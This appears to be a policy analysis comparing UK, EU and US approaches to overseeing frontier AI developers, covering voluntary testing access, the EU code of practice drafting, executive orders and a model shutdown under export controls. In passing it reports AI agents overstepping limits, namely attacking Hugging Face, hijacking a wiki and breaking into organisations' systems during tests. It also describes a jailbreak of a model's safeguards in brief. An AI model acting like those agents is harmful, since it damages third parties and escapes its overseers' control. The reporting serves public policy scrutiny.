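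Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeated the Telegraph's explanation that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. Narayan (2026) gave Parliament his own account the next day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. He mentioned talks with both the developers and the US government, at the UN General Assembly in New York and at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He told MPs that the purpose had been to "retain" AISI's access, although AISI had temporarily lost some of it. The only model he named as under evaluation was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico's report had been about OpenAI and Anthropic.

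By December, AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards turned off. It could hardly have run these tests without OpenAI's help, so OpenAI, at least, was giving it real access again.

### From cooperation to a limited power

Narayan argued in his statement of 12 October that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own products. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also told developers to listen when their scientists warn of serious danger, and not to release a system whose risks they cannot adequately control.

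Most of what Narayan announced concerned the government's own defences. Officials had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 collections of government code in 18 departments, and he extended that programme. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department would plan how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm. The government would also explore how British hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting to the prime minister, would lead the wider work.

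Narayan said that he was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could cover near misses and the risk of losing control of an AI system. Ministers had introduced the bill in November 2025 to update the cybersecurity duties of organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water, rather than to regulate AI developers. It would also extend those duties to data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT. All these organisations would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

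A week later, on 19 October, ministers went further and tabled the amendment, which Smith reported would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms. This would be the first British legal power covering the access that AISI now gets by asking companies for it.

A power to inspect is still much less than the 2024 bill would have provided. Officials could choose when to use it, but developers would not have to submit each new model and wait for a result before release. The power would also be hard to use against a company whose staff, computers and unreleased models are in California, because access to them would probably still require the company's cooperation, and perhaps the US government's.

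The government plans to consult the industry on how the powers would work, so developers will have another chance to shape them. The Gunning tests would probably apply this time, because the proposal is specific and directly affects a small group of companies. If they do, a developer could challenge an unfair process in court. Parliament could still change or reject the amendment.

### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee praised AISI's work as invaluable but listed ten gaps that it cannot fill. The table compares these gaps with what Narayan had announced five weeks earlier.

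| Gap | Narayan's announcements of 12 October |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Nothing |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Access continues by agreement |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The government will explore using British hardware |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Nothing specific to developers |
| Evidence of safety before release | AISI tests models by agreement |
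| Mandatory incident reporting | Ministers are considering how to identify and report near misses |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | A request not to release a system that a company cannot control |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing |
| Liability and redress | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A request that companies listen to their scientists |

The October amendment would partly fill the gap on access but do little about most of the other gaps. "Irreversible release" refers mainly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot take back the copies once it has published such a model, so a test after release comes too late to prevent misuse.

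Another weakness of AISI's agreements is that good relations with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not address the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese developers make many of the most capable ones, and the committee warned that these could spread widely through the British economy because they are cheap and easy to obtain.

The committee presented a statute as compatible with growth. It quoted estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, and argued that people and businesses will adopt AI widely only if they trust it. Recent incidents had damaged that trust. The argument is reasonable, but the estimates are of AI's potential, and the committee's summary includes no comparable figure for how much a safety law would increase trust or adoption.

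The committee recommended five approaches together:

- targeted laws for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
- an international convention

The duty to prevent harm would change the relationship with developers most. At present a developer can choose what to test and what to share with AISI, and still be within the law if the result is a disaster that nobody had specifically prohibited. Under a general duty, it would have to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. It is hard to decide which steps are adequate when nobody has defined an acceptable level of risk, so the committee puts that definition first on its list.

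In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not be best adapted to where AI is going. Byrne's committee agreed that regulation must become more flexible, but it saw this as a reason to design the law differently rather than go without one.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds set out the government's position on the BBC on 6 December. His worry was that Britain might pass a law and lose access to the frontier models because of it. He argued that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his view that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because that would be counter-productive. He did not think any one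 country could pass such a law on its own.

Reynolds spoke days after Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. The two positions are compatible if companies can make such testing the norm voluntarily, but the events of September cast doubt on that.

If Parliament required testing, developers might decide that Britain was not worth the trouble and keep their best models out of it. They already sell in the EU, which imposes binding duties on them, but a company would lose far more customers by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain. The risk would depend heavily on the law's design. A two-week test by an institute that already knows the developer's models would burden developers little, unlike an open-ended licensing process in which a British official could delay a worldwide launch.

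According to the Guardian, officials worry more narrowly that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government creates a new regulator. This is plausible, because companies speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. A government could reduce the problem by keeping the testers separate from the enforcers, but it could not remove it, because a regulator would be of little use if it never learned what the testers had found.

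However, having no law does not protect access. In September, the White House intervened even though Britain had imposed nothing on Anthropic or OpenAI. If American policy is the main threat to AISI's access, keeping British law light addresses the wrong risk, unless a British law would itself provoke Washington. Reynolds may well fear that, since he described much of the AI race as great power competition between the United States and China.

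Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Byrne says. But such terms would not have obliged Anthropic to show Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September, because the company had offered the model only to American organisations. The model could still have mattered to British security, because hackers can attack Britain from abroad.

A law would have made more difference for a model on general sale. The developer would have had to choose between ignoring the White House and delaying its British launch. A delay might have made British customers wait a few weeks, but the developer would have lost sales during that time, giving it a commercial reason to press Washington for a quick answer. Under the voluntary arrangement, it could launch in Britain on schedule while AISI waited.

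Both sides want international rules. Burnham promised at the UN to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, and Byrne's committee has called for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention that year. They disagree about whether to legislate at home in the meantime. The committee concedes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. This supports Reynolds's position, but it also means that Britain will depend on other governments whether or not it legislates.

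Under the conditions that the science department set in 2024, evidence that voluntary measures had failed would count in favour of a law. Such evidence counts for much less if Reynolds's objection, the fear of losing access, decides the matter, because the less reliably developers cooperate, the more anxious ministers will be to protect the cooperation that remains. Developers also now know that the business secretary opposes compulsory testing, eight weeks after the AI minister promised to legislate wherever necessary. That weakens the threat of regulation, which gives them a reason to keep cooperating.

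## How did the EU write a code with the companies it covers?

The EU passed its law and then asked developers to help work out what it meant, while Britain is still arguing about whether to put legal duties on frontier developers. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to companies that make general-purpose models. Its terms are so broad that thirteen independent experts spent nine months writing the detail in a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people could comment, and the developers also met the experts separately. The experts published three drafts before the final code, so readers can compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

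### What Article 56 offers and threatens

The Act calls developers "providers". Under Article 53, nearly all of them must document their models, inform the businesses that build on them and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it.

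Codes of practice are meant to settle such questions. *Article 56* allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to invite all providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". Developers later took this difference in wording to mean that they ranked higher. Their critics could cite another paragraph of the article, under which a code should take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, including the people AI affects.

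According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that signs the code can rely on it to show compliance, and officials will focus on checking whether the company follows it. Officials expect a company that does not sign to explain its own approach, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. They warn that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that chapter. It can also withdraw from the code at any time.

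MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the code's benefit to companies as a presumption of compliance. That seems too strong, since the preambles of the first and third drafts state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Article 56 also let the Commission write common rules itself, subject to a vote by a committee of member states, if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission can also approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a recently retired Commission director, and Oueslati argued that general validity would make the code the official benchmark even for companies that had refused to sign. On this reading, a developer could not count on blocking a draft it disliked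 by withdrawing.

### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office opened a written consultation in July 2024 and received 427 submissions. On 30 September it launched the drafting at an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, and it divided the work among four groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models that pose systemic risk.

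The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to run the groups. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, among the criteria. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

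Only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Each working group had about 300 members, who could answer polls, send in questions, fill in a questionnaire or apply to speak. According to MediaLaws, the organisers chose ten speakers in advance for each meeting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that members could not unmute themselves and could respond to a speaker only with emojis.

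Developers could do all of this and also attend their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified these workshops by saying that developers are the code's main addressees. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the process. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes never reached them.

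The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and allowed two weeks for comments. They received 354 written submissions and published a second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. Participants had until 15 January to respond, and 336 did. Thirteen people can hardly have weighed 354 submissions in detail in three weeks, so a company that could explain its objection to the chairs in person had an advantage over one that could only comment in writing.

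The third draft was due in mid-February 2025 and appeared on 11 March. The chairs then missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* cites press reports that participants needed more time to respond to the draft and to a separate Commission consultation. The chairs held further talks with developers before the final text came out on 10 July. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the code was adequate.

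### What changed between the drafts

The table follows seven provisions from the first draft to the final text.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |
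| Large-scale discrimination | One of six risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Optional | Not among the four compulsory risks, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Data sets from third parties | Reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Reasonable measures to reduce the risk | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, plus a ban in the terms of use |
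| Contact point for copyright holders | Encouraged | Required | Required, with a way to complain |
| Performance indicators | Planned | None | None |
| Publication of safety frameworks and reports | Required, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |

Developers wanted to remove compulsory external assessment. After the first draft, the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, published by an American technology trade association, objected that EU legislators had already rejected the idea when negotiating the Act. It argued that developers had the technical expertise themselves, that very few outside bodies could do the work in time, and that each company should decide whether to involve them.

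The chairs kept the requirement for external evaluation but added exceptions. These matter because the developer makes the first judgement about whether its own model is safe enough to qualify. The first draft was not strict either, since it never defined "sufficient" testing and the commitment it belonged to applied only "as appropriate". The final version at least makes external evaluation the normal case and requires a signatory that goes without it to justify the omission, and British law has nothing comparable.

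The companies were more successful on discrimination. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had listed six systemic risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft split risks into compulsory and optional tiers, and kept discrimination in the compulsory one. Google and Microsoft then used identical words to ask for it to become optional, in confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The chairs made it optional in the third draft.

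The sequence suggests that the lobbying worked, but the chairs also had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination may not fit that definition, because much weaker models can discriminate too. The digital rights group CDT called this reading of the Act too narrow in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), and pointed out that one of the Act's recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risk. In a letter reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament also called the narrowing of the law through a code a "dangerous, undemocratic move".

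The protest had some effect. The four compulsory risks on the final list are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer still decides whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk, but it now has to consider the question.

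Copyright was the most contested subject. A lobbying paper by BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter. A non-profit worker involved in the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry put up far more resistance on copyright than on external evaluation.

Google and Microsoft objected in particular to having to check the copyright status of data sets they obtain from others, arguing that this would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. The third draft weakened the measure and the final text dropped it. This is the clearest case in the code of a provision being removed after companies objected to it specifically. Its removal leaves a large gap, because a developer can respect every website owner's wishes when its own software collects data and still train on a collection that somebody else assembled from pirated books.

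Other copyright measures got stronger. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft prohibited copyright-infringing uses of a model, and the third replaced the ban with reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. The final text restored a ban in the terms of use and added technical safeguards. It also requires signatories to exclude known piracy sites when crawling the web, whereas the first draft required only "reasonable measures". The final code contains five copyright measures, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The trade association had wanted the chairs to remove everything that went beyond existing copyright law.

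It is less clear who brought about the last two changes in the table. The chairs promised performance indicators in the first draft, offered some examples in the second, and told participants in the third not to expect any. Article 56 calls for such indicators "as appropriate", and the Commission accepted their absence because the code was new and signatories differed so much in capacity. Without indicators, outsiders will find it harder to tell a company that follows the code well from one that barely follows it. The weaker publication terms have a similar effect, since the public now sees summaries at most.

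### Too much access, or too little?

Both sides complained about the process while it was going on. Corporate Europe Observatory objected mainly to the developers' workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invited organisations. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

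By June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati were making the more serious charge that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society groups praised the drafting as inclusive but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Many of the charities involved had one or two people following the whole process, while a large company can assign several lawyers to a draft that arrives just before Christmas.

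Developers, by contrast, complained that they had too little influence. In an article for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, two lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini calculated that developers were only about 4% of participants. They argued that Article 56 entitled developers to a more prominent role, that the chairs were mostly academics with little practical experience, and that other participants might "hijack" the process. Google told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

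Developers probably did make up about 4% of participants, but they were not marginal. Four per cent of 1,000 participants is 40, and few companies in the world build such models. Counted by organisation, the developers' share was nearer 8%, if the workshop list had just over 30 names and the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. More importantly, participants never voted. The chairs decided, so influence depended on whose arguments they heard and took seriously, and developers had their own series of meetings with the people who wrote the code.

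The changes in the text do not support the developers' complaint either. The chairs removed the check on third-party data and downgraded discrimination after the developers objected. If the chairs had followed the majority of participants, both provisions would probably have survived, because copyright holders and rights groups pressed hard for them.

The Commission openly announced the workshops that gave developers privileged access, but how much that access influenced the code is harder to judge. External assessment stayed in the code even though the trade association asked for its removal after the first draft. In the final round, when their access was most exclusive, developers got rid of the remaining duty on third-party data but had to accept firmer rules on infringing output and some attention to fundamental rights. If the companies had captured the code, the changes would probably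 all have gone in their favour.

Developers also had political support outside the workshops. In February 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". In April, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter calling the code excessively burdensome. Developers might have won some of the same changes without any workshops. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the workshops from those of this support while the workshop minutes remain private.

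Developers' strongest leverage was that they could refuse to sign. A voluntary code that no leading company signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and the companies knew it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the code was "going to be a joke", so the drafters would concede enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati saw the same problem but thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because the Act would bind the companies whether they signed or not. Article 56 also let the Commission write common rules if the code failed, which should have made a refusal less worrying. But writing those rules takes time, and the Commission would have had to begin in the month that the duties took effect.

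Campaigners and industry lawyers did share a concern about the three outside bodies the Commission had hired to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. Insiders said their work included reviewing or summarising written comments. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Accenture, which works with several of the large developers, had bought Intellera. CEPS's paying members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

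The Wilson Sonsini lawyers had warned early on against letting consultants screen stakeholders' submissions. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory was among the groups that complained to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied the EU's conflict-of-interest rules, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. Still, whoever condenses hundreds of submissions for 13 busy authors has some influence over what they notice, and the Commission could easily have published the summaries.

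### Who signed?

Virkkunen urged every developer to sign the code. In a press release quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, she said it was "aligned with" the needs of the stakeholders who had helped to design it. Most of the large developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

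Meta said in February 2025, five months before the final text was ready, that it would not sign the code as it then stood. It confirmed its refusal in July, saying the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties another way. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

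At first, if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply. The Commission also had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models, whether or not they had signed, during the first year, which ended in August 2026.

### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models to examine them, including Anthropic's Mythos. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

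OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Both companies had signed the code, so signing it evidently did not guarantee cooperation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

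Over the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials were in talks with both companies by the next day, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of [the Hugging Face attack] from a corporate blog".

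OpenAI did file an incident report with the EU over another case, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that nobody had shown measurable harm and that it was unclear whether the Act sets a reporting deadline for such a case. The chairs' first draft of the code would have addressed such cases by committing signatories to report "near-misses" as well as serious incidents, but the corresponding commitment in the third draft mentions only serious incidents.

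In October the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, including whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape, and how companies monitor the use of their models. They also cover external evaluation, which the industry had tried to keep out of the code.

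Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was more cautious, saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

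The Commission's main difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it never released, but the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company puts a model on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this reading, since it refers to risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use.

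The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a court held that the research exemption covers the summer's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic could have broken a commitment in the code without breaching the Act.

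## What has the United States obtained through negotiated commitments?

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but Congress has passed no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Instead, two administrations have negotiated with the companies since 2023. The Biden administration obtained promises about testing and disclosure and, for a while, a duty to report. The Trump administration has obtained early access to models, a say in when some of them go on sale, and a promise to hire auditors. However, the Trump administration was also using export controls and a Pentagon blacklisting against one of the companies, so its results are weak evidence of what negotiation alone can achieve.

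### The promises of July 2023

On 4 May 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Twelve days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Congress did not create one. White House officials privately worked out a list of promises with the companies, and on 21 July President Biden announced that seven had agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

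The companies made eight commitments:

- have insiders and outsiders attack models before release to find dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
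- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Several companies were already doing some of this. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release that March. Many of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the text did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept them. Researchers later scored the companies and found large differences. Both sides treated the promises as a stopgap until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

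Part of the list became binding three months later, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to government. But Biden also invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to disclose how they protected the model's weights and what their red-teaming had found.

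Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting the previous September but never finished it. The August 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI lasted longer but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not cover every frontier developer.

### What developers wanted from the AI Action Plan

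Three days after rescinding Biden's order, Trump told his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The White House science office asked for public comments in February 2025 and allowed about five weeks. Officials put the more than 10,000 responses online in April. Because this was a request for information and not a proposed rule, they did not have to explain what they did with the replies. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the plan and the three executive orders that Trump published with it on 23 July.

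The table compares some of the main requests from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the plan.

| Who asked | Request, March 2025 | Final plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | A federal approach that overrides state laws on frontier models | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award funding; state laws stay in force | Partly met |
| OpenAI and Google | Protection for training models on copyrighted material | Nothing | Ignored |
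| Google | Faster permits for energy projects | Faster permits for data centres and power supply | Met |
| Anthropic | Government capacity to test models for national security risks | CAISI should evaluate frontier models with their developers | Met |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports, including Nvidia's H20 | Better enforcement and fewer loopholes; nothing on the H20 | Partly met |

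The administration already had reasons to favour most of the requests that succeeded. Trump wanted data centres built quickly, and testing for national security risks fitted a plan that Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarised as calling for "constant vigilance" against foreign adversaries. Submissions could have affected the details, but readers cannot tell from the plan whether they did, because officials did not credit any idea to a commenter.

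Copyright is a better test of influence, because OpenAI pressed hard on it. The company warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The plan did not mention copyright, but in his speech on the day of its release, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book a model learns from. The developers therefore had the president's sympathy but no policy to cite in the lawsuits that copyright holders had already brought against them.

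On chips, Anthropic faced opposition from Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China. Officials restricted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, about a week before the plan came out. A request from one part of the industry can therefore fail because another part has asked for the opposite.

OpenAI and Google made more progress on state laws after the plan. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself repeal those laws.

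### The June 2026 order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking skills alarmed officials, and the administration began drafting an executive order on access to such models. The May draft would have let the government see a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners, and some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House postponed the signing after it had already invited AI executives. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that Trump had reportedly worried the draft would slow American companies competing with Chinese ones.

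Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. It told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count.
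3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, can fix their weaknesses first.

The process is voluntary, and this section of the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration had little choice, since it cited no statute that would have let it require licences, and an article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt to require them without statutory authority.

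Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. It gave the government a third of the time allowed in the May draft and no explicit means of enforcement. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration still had little appetite for regulating the industry. That was a fair reading of the text, but it was out of date within two weeks.

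### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same system released to the general public with more safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

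The government has not published the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies an "is informed" letter as the most likely basis. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs an export licence for some activity. They take effect immediately, without notice or public comment. Officials had often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the directive to Anthropic was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

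Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal theory plausible but incomplete. Export law can clearly cover model weights, but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives them. The law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to some remote access. Anthropic might therefore have won part of a lawsuit.

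The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

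Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

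Outsiders cannot determine whether the withdrawal was justified while the government keeps its evidence secret. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to invent a flaw, so there probably was one. It is much more doubtful that the flaw justified withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the withdrawal as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which made it easier to believe that officials were punishing the company.

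Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private testers before launching Fable 5, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. This cooperation did not protect Anthropic. A developer that passes tests under a voluntary agreement gets no promise that officials will leave the model alone afterwards.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company also offered to let federal authorities test new frontier models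 before release. The government thus used an export control to obtain what the June order had asked companies to provide voluntarily.

In return, Anthropic got its models and a say in how to judge the severity of jailbreaks. It had just lost a dispute over whether one was serious. It would now work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale and a shared plan for responding to jailbreaks, which it hoped would become the basis of rules for the whole industry.

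### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Adam Conner (2026) called the result of the Trump administration's steps a de facto licensing system. He had made the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

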